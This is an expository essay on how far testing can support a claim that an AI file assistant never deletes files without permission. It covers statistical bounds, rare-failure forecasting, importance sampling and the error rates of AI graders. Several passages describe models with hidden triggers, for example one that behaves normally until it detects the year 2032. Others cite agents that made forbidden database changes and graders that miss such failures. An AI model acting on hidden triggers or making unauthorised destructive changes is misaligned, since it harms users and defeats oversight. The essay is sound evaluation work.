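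The method protects against careless assumptions about failure rates the assessor has said nothing about, but not against a 50% figure that is too high. Littlewood and Strigini warned in 1993 that such beliefs need a scientific foundation, and that software engineers often made strong claims for their methods with little evidence. The company could base its figure on the records of earlier versions.

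### When a finding of absence rests on too few tests

AI developers now routinely test models for dangerous capabilities before release. In *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?*, Bukkapatnam and Karuturi observe that such tests readily show that a model can do something, but seldom show rigorously that it can't. They ask evaluators to name a threshold success rate and to conclude that a capability is absent only if the results would be improbable at that rate or any higher one. When they applied this standard to published evaluations, they found that several widely cited findings of absence rested on too few trials to support the claims made. For example, 50 trials without a success rule out only success rates above 5.8%, at 95% confidence.

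Bukkapatnam and Karuturi also propose a *sequential* test, in which the evaluator checks the evidence after every trial and stops as soon as it is strong enough. Suppose the company wants to show that the assistant's failure rate is below one in 1,000, and expects it to be about one in 10,000. A test that allows no failures would need 2,995 trials, but an assistant as good as expected would have about a one in four chance of not passing. With a fixed plan of 4,742 trials that allows one failure, the same assistant would have a 92% chance of passing.

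In the sequential version, the company keeps a running likelihood ratio, which compares how probable the results are if the failure rate is one in 10,000 with how probable they are if it is one in 1,000. Each clean test raises the ratio by about 0.09%, and each failure divides it by ten. The company stops and makes its claim when the ratio reaches 20. With no failures, this takes 3,327 tests, 30% fewer than the fixed plan, and each failure adds about 2,560 more. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi report average savings of up to 40% when the capability is absent. The sequential version saves tests because it adds extra ones only when failures occur, so it saves none compared with a plan that already requires a perfect record.

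If the company tests for 20 behaviours and lists the ones it believes are absent, each at 95% confidence, the list may well contain an error, because each test adds another chance of a mistake. The *Bonferroni correction* divides the permitted 5% error among the 20 tests, which raises the limit on each behaviour's rate from 3/*n* (the rule of three) to 6/*n*. For 100 behaviours the limit is 7.6/*n*, so it rises slowly as behaviours are added. The company needs no correction if the only claim it will make is that all 20 are absent. That claim can be false only if at least one behaviour is present above the threshold, and the test for that behaviour has at most a 5% chance of missing it.

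### Choosing tests along the way

Auditors often use the results so far to decide what to test next and when to stop, which can invalidate an ordinary statistical test. Suppose an assistant fails once in 10,000 tasks on average. It has a 37% chance of passing 10,000 tests in a row. If the company runs five separate series of that length and publishes only the best, it has a 90% chance of reporting no failures. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (Zhou, Vossler and colleagues, 2026) notes that someone who keeps checking an ordinary significance test after every result is certain to get a false positive eventually.

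Their solution treats an audit as a series of bets. A developer might claim a success rate of at least 90% on every sizeable group of inputs, while an auditor suspects that the rate for one group is much lower, perhaps 60%. The auditor starts with $1 and bets everything on each result. A failure multiplies the stake by 4 (40% divided by 10%), and a success multiplies it by two-thirds (60% divided by 90%). If the success rate is 90%, the stake neither grows nor shrinks on average, since 0.1 × 4 + 0.9 × 2/3 = 1. The auditor then has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching $20, whichever groups they choose and whenever they stop. Three failures in a row would turn the $1 into $64, and the auditor could reject the developer's claim.

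Passing an audit of this kind is harder to interpret. Zhou and colleagues set up a second series of bets against the auditor's claim that the search will eventually find a weak group. If the bets against it succeed, they show only that the model has passed this auditor's search. A pass means that the model does well on all groups only if the search is bound to find any weak group in the long run, and Zhou and colleagues warn against making that inference from a weak auditor's results. Even a perfect search would cover only groups above a chosen size, so an assistant that always deleted files in response to one request in a million could pass.

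Zhou and colleagues sometimes reached rigorous conclusions after as few as 20 cases, which is possible because the failures in question are common. Twenty successes in a row rule out a success rate below about 86%, but by the rule of three, ruling out a rate below 99.99% takes about 30,000 in a row.

### Repeated prompts and long tasks

The rule of three applies to independent tests, and 10,000 runs may include fewer than 10,000 of them. In *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling*, Broadwater (2026) ran each of a set of safety prompts 100 times at several settings. About 5.5% of replies failed at temperature 0 and 7.6% at temperature 1. Safety benchmarks usually run each prompt only once, and Broadwater found that models that looked alike after three or fewer runs could differ substantially after many. A prompt that draws a bad reply 5.5% of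 the time has an 84% chance of producing no failures in three runs.

However, a test that repeats a few requests many times can miss failures that a more varied test would find. Suppose the assistant always deletes something on 1% of requests and never fails on the rest. If the company runs 100 different requests 100 times each, there is a 37% chance that it includes none of the bad ones and sees no failures in 10,000 runs. With 10,000 different requests, the chance of missing them all is practically zero. To estimate the failure rate across customers' tasks, the company should therefore use new requests rather than repeats. Repeats are useful for finding out whether a particular request is safe.

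Long tasks raise a related problem, because an agent may try the same thing many times. Evaluators sometimes divide a dangerous task into milestones and test the agent on each one from a prepared starting point. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) shows that what a clean record means in these tests depends on how much progress the agent loses when an attempt fails. Suppose there are four milestones, and the agent has a 1% chance of passing each one at any attempt. Its chance of finishing within 100 attempts is about one in a million if every failure sends it back to the beginning, but about 1.8% if it keeps its progress, because it then needs only four successes in total.

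The same clean record can therefore support very different claims. Suppose an agent fails all ten attempts at each of four milestones. Evaluators can then be 97.5% confident that it has at most a 1% chance of finishing the task within 169 attempts if failures erase all progress, but only within 10 attempts if they erase none. To cover 10,000 times as many attempts, evaluators need about ten times as many tests if failures erase all progress, and about 10,000 times as many if they erase none. The file assistant often keeps its progress, including its mistakes. If it redefines the home directory early in a session, the wrong setting may still be in place when it runs a delete command an hour later.

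This kind of evidence takes little testing to gather because each milestone is much easier to reach than the whole task. It depends on the untested assumption that, whatever has happened earlier, the agent is never more likely to pass a milestone in real use than from the prepared starting point. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues give an example in which this assumption fails. If a hidden condition makes an agent succeed at everything in 1% of campaigns and at nothing in the rest, tests of two separate milestones will each show a 1% success rate. Multiplying these rates suggests that the agent will pass both milestones in two attempts once in 10,000 campaigns, but it will actually do so once in 100.

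## Can very rare failures be measured without waiting for them?

Counting only passes and failures discards most of the information a test could provide. Suppose the assistant had a 1% chance of issuing a destructive command on one request and a one-in-a-trillion chance on another, and happened to issue it on neither. Both tests would count as passes, but a developer who can read the model's token probabilities could see that the first request was far more dangerous.

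Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, studied how to use such information to estimate the probability of an output that sampling would almost never produce. Their small models always chose the most likely token, so an output was rare only because few inputs led to it. Angell and colleagues instead studied how rarely a model sampled a harmful reply to a given request. Customers of the file assistant face both kinds of rare failure.

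### Forecasting from the riskiest requests

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) begin with the *elicitation probability* of each test request, the chance that a reply to it shows the behaviour. They usually approximate this by choosing one specific bad output and multiplying the model's probabilities for its tokens. This takes a single pass through the model and doesn't require the model to produce the output.

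Jones and colleagues then convert each probability *p* into a score, −log(−log *p*), using natural logarithms. A probability of one in 100 million scores about −2.9, and one in a million scores about −2.6. According to *extreme value theory*, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample, the tails of many distributions come to resemble one of three standard shapes. Jones and colleagues assume the Gumbel shape. If they are right, the logarithm of the share of requests above a given score falls in a straight line as the score rises. They fit the line to the ten highest scores and extend it to the number of requests expected in use.

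Suppose that among the assistant's 10,000 test requests, the riskiest has a one-in-a-million (10⁻⁶) chance of leading to a deletion and the tenth riskiest has a one-in-100-million (10⁻⁸) chance. On a straight line through these two points, each tenfold increase in the number of requests multiplies the exponent by 6/8, or three-quarters.

| Number of requests | Chance that the riskiest one leads to a deletion | Source |
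|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 in 100 million | Tests |
| 10,000 | 1 in a million | Tests |
| 100,000 | 1 in 32,000 | Forecast |
| 1 million | 1 in 2,400 | Forecast |
| 10 million | 1 in 340 | Forecast |

Adding up the risk of all 10 million requests along the same line gives about a 3% chance of at least one deletion. By Laplace's rule, the same number of clean tests left a 99.9% chance. The forecast is much lower because it uses how improbable the deletions were, but it is also fragile. If the riskiest test request had a one in 10 million chance of causing a deletion instead of one in a million, the last figure in the table would be one in 49,000. Fitting the line to all ten scores makes it less dependent on any one of them, though Jones and colleagues still found their forecasts sensitive to which requests were in the test set.

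Their main experiments used requests about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, two Claude models from 2024 and the base models behind them. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 requests to forecast how risky the riskiest request would be among 10,000 to 90,000. The average error was 1.7 powers of ten, or a factor of about 50, although 72% of forecasts were within a factor of ten. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have been wrong by a factor of about 3,000 or more on average. About a third of the forecasts were too low, which is more dangerous than being too high. A simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores was too low 72% of the time.

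Forecasts from 900 requests to 90,000 did better, with 86% within a factor of ten of the actual value. Jones and colleagues used 1,000 test requests to forecast the chance of at least one bad output in up to 500,000 requests, and these forecasts were off by a factor of about 20 on average. A smaller experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku counted any reply containing a key term, not just one exact output, and its forecasts for the riskiest request were off by a factor of only 1.5 on average.

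This method gives an estimate with no margin of error. It relies on the assumptions that the line continues beyond the observed data and that customers' requests come from the same source as the tests. Jones and colleagues checked the method over gaps of up to about a thousandfold, which is also the gap between the assistant's 10,000 tests and its 10 million tasks. The company would also have to account for many different destructive commands, because a forecast for one exact command doesn't cover the others.

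### Sampling more often where failures are likely

*Importance sampling* makes failures more common in the tests, then corrects for this when estimating the failure rate. Suppose 1% of customers' requests involve oddly named folders, and the assistant makes an unauthorised deletion on one in 1,000 of these but never on other requests. Its overall failure rate is one in 100,000, so 10,000 ordinary tests would have a 90% chance of finding nothing. If the company uses odd folder names in 9,000 of the tests, it should see about nine deletions. Odd names make up 90% of these tests but only 1% of real requests, so each deletion counts as 1/90 of a failure. The nine deletions therefore count as 0.1 failures in 10,000 tests, which matches the true rate of one in 100,000.

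The other 1,000 tests have to represent 99% of real requests. Suppose the assistant also fails on one ordinary request in 50,000, for a reason nobody suspects. Its true failure rate is then about one in 34,000. The 1,000 tests have a 98% chance of missing the new problem, in which case the company still reports one in 100,000. In the remaining 2% of cases, the company usually sees one such failure, counts it as 9.9 failures and reports about one in 1,000. The method is *unbiased*, meaning its average over many repetitions would be right, but a company that runs it once will probably get a figure about three times too low.

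An algorithm can search for the requests most likely to cause failures. In *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) tested three small models on school maths problems, each with about 100,000 versions that differed in their names and numbers. After each round, their algorithm was more likely to choose values that had appeared in failures. On one problem, 82% of the failures by OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b occurred when a particular fraction was 2/7. For one model and problem, the method needed 156 times fewer runs than random testing to produce an equally precise estimate, though most reductions were under tenfold.

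Kim and colleagues also calculated 99% confidence intervals, and reported only settings in which at least 98 of 100 repeated intervals contained the true failure rate. They could check this because they had already run the models on all the versions. A company that doesn't know the true rate couldn't make the same check. If a model never fails during the search, the algorithm has nothing to learn from, so in those cases Kim and colleagues reported the ordinary upper limit from a million runs without a failure, 0.00053%.

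Angell and colleagues apply importance sampling to the model's random sampling of replies. They draw replies from an altered copy of the model that misbehaves more readily, then weight each harmful reply by how much less probable it is under the original. Suppose the original writes a destructive command once in 25,000 replies and the altered copy writes it once in ten. In 500 replies from the copy, the command should appear about 50 times. Each appearance counts as 1/2,500 of a failure, because the original is 2,500 times less likely to write the command, so the estimated rate is 0.02 failures in 500 replies, or one in 25,000.

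One study tested five open models on 313 harmful requests. When Meta's Llama-3.1-8B always took the most likely token, it gave a harmful reply to 1.6% of the requests. When it sampled 10,000 replies to each request, it gave at least one harmful reply to 74% of them. Importance sampling matched the results of these long runs with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and could estimate a probability of around one in 10,000 from 500 samples.

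The comparison left out requests for which the 10,000 ordinary samples contained no harmful reply, so it didn't test the method on the rarest failures. For one request, the estimated chance of a harmful reply from Microsoft's Phi-4 was five in a trillion, which is too small to check by ordinary sampling. For another model, the estimate on the same request was exactly zero, yet one innocent rewording had an estimated 14% chance of a harmful reply. The method gives an estimate, not an upper limit. It requires access to the model's weights, and it works well only if the altered copy readily produces the kinds of failure that matter in the original.

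Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, tested importance sampling over inputs on Wu and Hilton's small models, for which about 4 billion runs had established true output rates between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. For the rarest outputs, the method often gave an estimate of zero because it never found an input that produced them.

Another of Wu and Hilton's methods can estimate the probability of a rare output without finding an input that produces it. The method records the model's internal activity on ordinary inputs, splits each record into two parts and pairs every first part with every second part. Ten thousand real inputs then yield 100 million artificial combinations, some of which may produce the rare output. This assumes that the two parts vary independently, which isn't quite true, and Parulekar and Liu found that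 the estimates tended to be too high, especially for the rarest outputs. Their own method was less biased, but its errors varied more from one output to another. It usually scored better when overestimates and underestimates were penalized equally, while Wu and Hilton's scored better when underestimates were penalized much more. Wu and Hilton's method would therefore better suit the photographer with the only copies of the wedding pictures, for whom underestimating the risk is much worse.

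### Reaching a rare event in stages

Researchers can estimate the chance of a one-in-10,000 event by splitting it into four steps, each with a one-in-ten chance once the previous step has happened. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, use this approach to study extremely long or repetitive replies. They keep the prompts that gave the most extreme replies, explore similar prompts, and repeat the process with a higher threshold. They then multiply the chances of the steps to estimate the chance of the final event, using as few as 200 runs in total. The method needs only the model's replies, so they could also apply it to GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, whose weights are not public.

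The method assumes that milder cases lead to severe ones. Unlike reply length, file deletion doesn't come in degrees, so the company would need a way to score near misses, such as by counting the files a proposed command would have affected. The prompts were also artificial strings of tokens, and Eshra and colleagues warn that their probabilities are useful for comparing models but do not estimate how often the behaviour occurs in deployment.

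### A bound with no confidence level

Nazeri and colleagues compute a lower bound on the probability that a model's reply to a given prompt is harmful, taking the grader's verdicts as correct. The possible replies form a tree that branches at every token. Their algorithm explores the branches that look most likely to lead to harm and adds up the probabilities of the replies that the grader marks as harmful. The total can be too low, because the algorithm leaves most of the tree unexplored, but it can't be too high. Finding one destructive command with a probability of one in 25,000 would prove that the assistant's failure probability on that prompt is at least that high, even if sampling had never produced the command.

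This is a lower bound on the probability of harm, so it can refute a claim that the model never produces a harmful reply, but it can't support one. To prove that the probability is below one in a million using the same method, the algorithm would have to find harmless replies whose probabilities add up to more than 99.9999%. If the model can choose among ten tokens at each step, there are up to 10¹²⁸ possible replies of 128 tokens.

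The experiments used Phi-4 and Llama 3.2 3B at temperatures from 0.2 to 1.0, drawing each token from the 10 or 20 most likely. Each comparison was limited to 1,000 generated tokens, and a full experiment with all its settings took about an hour on one Nvidia H100 chip. Ordinary sampling with the same token limit found no harmful replies and gave upper limits on their probability of between 4% and 28%, at 95% confidence. The proven lower bounds on that probability ranged from zero to about one in 750,000.

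The two bounds are far apart. For one prompt to Llama at temperature 0.8, the probability of harm could be anywhere from one in 1.7 million to one in 20. For one prompt to Phi-4 at temperature 1.0, the range is one in 44 trillion to about one in four. In three of the experiments, the grader only checked for three banned terms, so the bounds are exact for replies containing those terms but not necessarily for harmful replies.

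### A cause that never appeared in the tests

The forecasts and estimates work best when rare failures resemble something seen in testing. *Low probability estimation* (Hilton, 2025) gives the example of a model that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032. This failure is partly due to conditions changing between testing and use, but a separate cause of failure can be present from the first day.

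Suppose the assistant always deletes the home directory when a folder's name contains one particular character, which happens in one request in a million. There is a 99% chance that none of the 10,000 test requests involves such a folder. The ten riskiest test requests would then be the same as before, and the company would still forecast a 3% chance of any deletion in 10 million tasks, even though about ten deletions should be expected.

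The maths problems show that failures can have such specific triggers. One fraction caused most of a model's mistakes, while other fractions rarely caused any. Kim and colleagues found this trigger because it came up often enough in random versions of the problem.

Successful forecasts do little to answer the objection. Angell and colleagues used 30% of a set of 7,725 reworded requests to forecast the risk of the other 70%, and the forecast agreed well with the result. But the set contained 25 rewordings of each of 309 requests, divided at random, so nearly every request in the second group must also have appeared in the first in different words. Jones and colleagues likewise drew their test and deployment requests from the same source. These results are good evidence that risk changes predictably within a familiar kind of request, but not that a new kind will follow the same trend. A forecast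 could still reveal a trigger that a simple count of failures would miss if the trigger also makes similar requests slightly riskier, for example because other unusual characters confuse the assistant too.

A trigger must also leave some trace in the model's weights, even if no test sets it off. The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* proposes estimating the probability of a catastrophe from a model's internal structure, without finding an input that causes one. In its simplest example, an action is catastrophic only if 20 internal features are active at once, and each is active on 1% of inputs. The probability is one in 10⁴⁰ if the features are independent but one in 100 if they always occur together, so the estimate depends almost entirely on how the features are related.

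Wu and Hilton argue for this approach partly with the example of a hash function, which turns any text into a number that looks random. If a model misbehaved only when that number took one particular value, no practical search would find a text that triggered the misbehavior, but someone who understood the mechanism could still calculate how rare such texts were.

So far, the approach has worked best on untrained networks. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) calculates how the distribution of possible inputs changes from layer to layer in simple networks with random weights, without running any inputs. In some cases the method's error was more than 100 times smaller than that of sampling with the same amount of computation, and its advantage grew as the event became rarer. But random weights contain no learned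 trigger, so these experiments don't show that the method would find one in a trained language model.

For now, the company could treat its forecast as covering only the kinds of failure that its tests came close to, and allow separately for the rest. If the forecast gives a 3% chance of any deletion, and the company thinks there is a 5% chance of an unknown trigger that occurs once in a million requests, the combined chance is about 8%. The 10,000 tests barely reduce the 5%, because by the rule of three they exclude only triggers that affect more than about 0.03% of requests. The company could test any trigger its engineers can think of, such as unusual characters or future dates. To protect customers against the others, it would need something that blocks unauthorised deletions whatever causes them.

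## Does one reported failure refute the claim?

Tests and forecasts can make "never" more or less probable, but one real deletion makes it false. No number of instances proves a universal claim, because the next case may be an exception. Karl Popper put this asymmetry between proof and refutation at the centre of his philosophy of science.

However, the company only gets a report of a counterexample, from a grader or a customer, and the report may be mistaken. Popper allowed for this in his chapter *Falsifiability*, where he writes that a few stray observations against a theory will hardly lead scientists to reject it. They should treat it as falsified only when they discover a reproducible effect that refutes it.

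The rule that a failure must be reproducible to refute a claim suits laws of nature better than it suits a program that draws its words at random. Suppose the assistant deletes a customer's folder in response to a prompt that causes this once in 25,000 attempts. Engineers who run the prompt another 1,000 times have only about a 4% chance of seeing it happen again, even though the first deletion was real. Other people need to be able to repeat the check that the folder was deleted, for example by comparing the disk with a backup and reading the log of commands, but they don't need to reproduce the deletion.

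### How one mistake can sink a true theory

Williamson (2023), in *Overfitting and Degrees of Freedom*, imagines scientists who discard a theory for good as soon as anyone reports an observation against it. If they found a true theory, they would be in serious danger of discarding it because of a mistaken observation. For example, if each of 100 independent experiments had a 1% chance of wrongly contradicting the theory, it would have only a 37% chance of passing them all. Williamson calls such a method error-fragile, a term he credits to Joshua Alexander and Weinberg.

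Williamson thinks many philosophers come uncomfortably close to this when they reject a theory because of one thought experiment. They expect other philosophers to share the verdict, which rules out one person's mistakes. But people may judge cases using mental shortcuts that mislead everyone in the same way, and someone who judges more carefully may only be applying the same faulty shortcut more carefully.

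Another difficulty, which the physicist Pierre Duhem pointed out, is that a theory usually predicts an observation only with the help of auxiliary assumptions, such as how the apparatus works. As Mizrahi explains in *Don't Believe the Hype*, if a theory and an assumption together imply a prediction that fails, it follows only that at least one of them is false. Copernicus's opponents argued that if the Earth went round the Sun, the stars should seem to shift during the year, and nobody could see them do so. They had assumed that the stars were close enough for the naked eye to detect the shift. Jupiter's moons could count against Ptolemy's model only after Galileo had convinced his contemporaries that the telescope was trustworthy.

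Mizrahi concludes that philosophers can't refute a theory with an intuition until they have shown intuition to be a good instrument. This is right if "refute" means "disprove conclusively", but a contrary observation can still make a theory much less probable. The size of the drop depends on how often the instrument is wrong, and a company can measure that for its grader.

In *What Good are Counterexamples?*, Weatherson (2003) suggests that knowledge might be justified true belief after all, despite the strong intuition that Smith, in Gettier's job example, has a justified true belief without knowledge. A good theory should fit most intuitions, but it should also be simple, avoid unacceptable consequences and pick out a category that matters. The justified-true-belief theory does badly on intuitions but may do better than its rivals on the other criteria. Similarly, people once classed whales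 as fish, and we now reject that judgment because we have a better system of classification.

The company can't use this defence. Weatherson's argument relies on the idea that a word's meaning depends partly on which categories are worth having. Even if that idea helps determine what "knowledge" means, it doesn't affect whether a folder has disappeared.

### Ten false alarms in a faultless record

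In 10,000 tests of a faultless assistant, a grader with a 0.1% false-alarm rate will raise about ten false alarms and has only a 1 in 22,000 chance of raising none. A company that withdrew its claim at the first alarm would therefore almost certainly withdraw it even if it were true.

Counting the alarms is not much better. Suppose the assistant deletes files without permission once in 10,000 tasks, and the grader catches 80% of failures. The grader will raise 10.8 alarms on average instead of 10, which is too small a difference to detect in one set of tests. Each alarm has only about a 7% chance of being real. If a person then compares the disk with a backup, and such checks are right 99% of the time, a confirmed alarm is about 89% likely to be real, and a rejected alarm has less than a one in 1,000 chance of being real.

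Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, correct for the grader's errors statistically, without rechecking each alarm. If the grader flags a share *f* of good outputs and a share *t* of real failures, a model with a true failure rate of *R* will have a flagged rate of

*f* + (*t* − *f*)*R*

They estimate *f* and *t* from a small set of human-labelled outputs, and make the test stricter to allow for uncertainty in those estimates. This limits the chance of certifying an unsafe model.

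The correction is useful when failures are common, and one of their illustrations tolerates a failure rate of up to 25%, but it works poorly when failures are rare. The grader above would flag 0.108% of tasks for an assistant that fails once in 10,000, and 0.1% for a faultless one. Even if the company knew the grader's error rates exactly, it would need about 460,000 tests of a faultless assistant to have an even chance of showing, at 95% confidence, that the assistant fails less than once in 10,000 tasks. If a person reliably checked every flagged task, 37,500 tests would be enough, and about 37 of them would be flagged.

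### Failures that the grader misses

A clean test record is weaker evidence when the grader misses some failures. If the grader catches every failure, 10,000 clean tests show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is at most 0.030%, by the rule of three. If it catches only 80% of failures, that limit applies only to the failures it can detect, so the limit on all failures is 0.030% divided by 0.8, or about 0.037%. Over 10 million tasks, the higher limit allows about 3,700 deletions instead of 3,000.

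The company also has to measure the grader's 80% catch rate. If it plants 100 known deletions among the outputs and the grader finds 80, the true catch rate could be as low as 71%. Allowing for both this uncertainty and the uncertainty from sampling outputs, with 95% confidence overall, raises the upper limit on the failure rate to 0.052%.

This penalty is modest only if the grader has some chance of catching every kind of deletion. Suppose it recognises the usual delete command but never notices deletions made through Python. An assistant that deleted files through Python in one task in 100 would do so about 100 times in the tests and still get a clean record, then about 100,000 times in use. The tests would set no limit on how often such deletions could happen. Planted deletions would reveal the problem only if some of them used Python.

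### How accurate are AI graders?

Recent measurements of AI judges' error rates vary widely. The judge in *MBABench-2.0* (2026), which tests agents on financial spreadsheets, made few errors on clear-cut material. It graded 109 good examples and 109 with deliberate errors, three times each, and wrongly flagged a good example in one of 327 verdicts and missed an error in 11 of 327. Safety judges have raised far more false alarms. In *SARSteer* (2025), a study of models that respond to audio, the judge often flagged safe replies because of their topic. The judge in *Remembering More, Risking More* (2026), which studied agents with a memory of earlier tasks, raised 112 false alarms and missed two failures.

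The most relevant study for the makers of a file assistant is Im's *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026). AI agents handled 2,160 simulated conversations with airline and retail customers, and two people labelled 120 of them. In 11 of those 120, an agent had changed the database when it shouldn't have, for example by cancelling a reservation against the airline's policy. OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini, judging from the full transcripts, passed ten of the 11, and the stronger GPT-5.6 Sol passed six. When Im also gave Sol the policy, it failed all 11, but it also failed 40 of the 55 conversations that people had judged entirely correct.

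The table applies these error rates to the assistant's 10,000 tests. The last column assumes a person has checked every alarm and correctly rejected it.

| Grader | Good cases flagged | Failures missed | False alarms in 10,000 harmless tests | 95% limit on the failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *MBABench-2.0* | 1 of 327 verdicts | 11 of 327 verdicts | 31 | 0.031% |
| *SARSteer* | 43 of 314 | 3 of 186 | 1,370 | 0.030% |
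| *Remembering More, Risking More* | 112 of 678 | 2 of 177 | 1,650 | 0.030% |
| GPT-4.1-mini, in Im | 1 of 55 | 10 of 11 | 180 | 0.33% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, in Im | 11 of 55 | 6 of 11 | 2,000 | 0.066% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with the policy, in Im | 40 of 55 | 0 of 11 | 7,300 | 0.030% |

Im's rates come from few cases, chosen partly because the graders disagreed about them, so the rates probably aren't typical. The human labels were uncertain too. The two human labelers judged whether the agent had been right to change the database or leave it alone, and before discussing their differences, they agreed on only 75% of the conversations.

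Im also tried a simple rule that uses no AI. It fails a conversation if the database changed when the task called for no change, or stayed the same when the task called for one. The rule caught all 11 forbidden changes and wrongly failed only two of the 55 correct conversations. It was certain to catch all 11, though, because Im counted a change as forbidden only if the task didn't call for it. The rule missed 25 other conversations in which the agent should have changed the database but made the wrong change or made it at the wrong time.

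Asking an AI judge a second time would not have helped much. GPT-4.1-mini gave the same verdict twice on 98.2% of conversations but agreed with the benchmark's own scoring on only 56.2%. Like Weinberg's 95% device, it tended to repeat its mistakes.

Asking different judges may not help either. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compares four specialist safety judges with 6,642 human labels of replies to prompts designed to draw out harmful answers. On a sample split evenly between harmful and harmless replies, the judges did little better than chance. On some types of request, they were nearly unanimous and wrong. The study used only replies that another automatic judge had already flagged, which excluded the plain refusals that are easiest to grade. The four judges would therefore probably do better on an ordinary set of tests.

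A cautious judge is better than a lenient one for testing a "never" claim, because people can recheck its alarms. But developers can't assume that their judge is cautious. *UDHRBench* (2026), a human rights benchmark, found that Grok, Gemini and Fanar all missed violations more often than they raised false alarms. Fanar's misses outnumbered its false alarms by as much as 20 to one.

Counting missing verdicts as passes can also hide failures. In *RAG-Safety-Bench* (2026), Claude Opus 4.7 agreed with two human annotators on 95% and 96% of 100 examples, almost as often as they agreed with each other. But it returned an empty verdict on 5% of 6,920 replies, and the researchers counted these as "false", the same as replies that did not match the expected unsafe answer. If the file assistant's makers did the same, and verdicts were missing at the same rate, about 500 of their 10,000 tests would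 pass without a verdict.

### Preventing errors or correcting them later

Weinberg describes two ways to cope with fallible evidence. A field can set conditions for accepting results that are so strict that almost no errors get in, as mathematicians do with proofs. Others can then build on those results with little risk, but few people may have the skill to meet the conditions, and the field has to reject results that are merely very probable. Most sciences instead let some errors in and try to find and remove them later.

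After critics objected to his 2007 test of whether people can detect and correct a source's errors, Weinberg made the requirement a matter of degree. A field needs more ability to correct errors if it relies more on correction than on prevention, if its evidence is more likely to contain errors, and if errors more easily upset its conclusions. Its methods of correction must also suit the kinds of error it is prone to.

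An example from Nado shows how easily errors can lead to a false universal conclusion. Someone judges whether each of ten objects has two properties, F and G, and says yes every time. Eighteen of the 20 judgements are right, but one object lacks F and another lacks G. The person concludes that everything is F, that everything is G and that whatever is F is also G, but all three conclusions are false.

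A company that relies on an AI grader to support a claim that its model "never" fails scores high on all three of Weinberg's factors: it is counting on errors being corrected later, graders often err, and one error in either direction can make its conclusion wrong.

The company can prevent many errors by giving the grader less to decide. An ordinary program can list every file before and after each test, which reveals a deletion whatever command caused it. The grader then judges only whether the user had given permission, and only in the tests where a file disappeared. If there are 300 of these, a grader with a 0.1% false-alarm rate has a 74% chance of raising no false alarms, instead of 1 in 22,000. The program would still miss deletions on a cloud service it doesn't monitor, such as the deletion of PocketOS's database.

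Missed failures are harder to correct later than false alarms, because people recheck the alarms but have little reason to look at outputs that passed. If the grader missed one deletion, a person who read 500 of the 10,000 outputs would have a 5% chance of finding it. The company should therefore keep full recordings of its tests, not just the verdicts. If engineers later discover that the grader overlooks deletions made with Python, they can search the recordings for them instead of running the tests again.

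### When can a failure be explained away?

Popper conceded that people can always save a theory by adding an assumption, changing a definition or doubting the observer. He proposed a rule to limit each of these. A new assumption should make the theory easier to test. Anyone who changes a definition has changed the theory and must re-examine it as new. People who doubt an experiment that others can repeat should answer it with another experiment.

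When someone reports a deletion, rules like these separate replies that the company can check from replies that change the claim or leave it with no content.

| The company's reply | How to check it | What happens to the claim |
|---|---|---|
| The file is still there | Look at the disk | It survives if the reply is true |
| The user gave permission | Read the user's instructions | It survives if the reply is true |
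| The harness deleted the file, not the model | Read the command log | It survives only if it was about the model alone |
| Temporary files don't count | See whether the original claim excluded them | If not, the company is making a new, narrower claim |
| We have fixed the fault | Test the new version | It remains false of the old version |
| A properly working assistant would never do that | No test could show this to be wrong | It no longer says anything about what customers will experience |

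The last reply resembles a defence that Weatherson warns against, which is to argue that the theory is true and so every counterexample must be mistaken. A good explanation of a mistake needs independent support. Gilbert Ryle thought that ordinary acts such as scratching one's head were neither voluntary nor involuntary. Paul Grice replied that they are voluntary, but that it sounds odd to say so without a reason, such as a suspicion of wrongdoing. Grice's explanation was convincing because it relied on principles of conversation that people had other reasons to accept. Similarly, the company can more credibly blame the grader for an alarm if the grader makes the same mistake on planted examples.

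Adding exceptions to the claim can be reasonable once or twice, but the company could do it after every failure. It might say that the assistant never deletes files without permission, except in folders named "~", then add exceptions for long sessions and later for Python. Williamson describes the same fault in curve-fitting, where scientists call it *overfitting*. A curve with ten adjustable numbers can pass exactly through any ten measurements, even if some are wrong, but it will probably miss the next. The amended claim would likewise fit every past test but give customers little reason to expect no new kinds of failure.

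Reviewers who check alarms can also dismiss real failures. *Eval-Pair Matrix* (2026) tested AI judges on answers drawn from documents in which the researchers had planted false claims. When a judge flagged an answer that avoided the planted claim, the flag looked like a false alarm. People reviewed 25 of these apparent false alarms and found none that were genuine. In 22 cases, the judge had caught a different, real error. Similarly, a reviewer of the file assistant's tests might dismiss an alarm because no file had disappeared, and miss that the assistant had emptied one.

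The company's own staff would have reason to hope that each alarm was false. If they wrongly dismissed three in ten of the real deletions that the grader caught, the overall catch rate would fall from 80% to 56%, and the limit on the failure rate would rise from 0.037% to 0.053%. To reduce this risk, the company could use outside reviewers and mix the flagged outputs with others that passed, without telling the reviewers which were which. It should also write down what counts as a deletion and as permission before anyone sees the results.

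## What if the model behaves differently outside the tests?

Careful reviewers can make the verdicts on all 10,000 tests trustworthy, but those verdicts cover only what the assistant did in the tests. Tests are *representative* when their cases are drawn in the same way as the cases the assistant meets in use. The rule of three and the forecasts from risky requests both assume representative tests.

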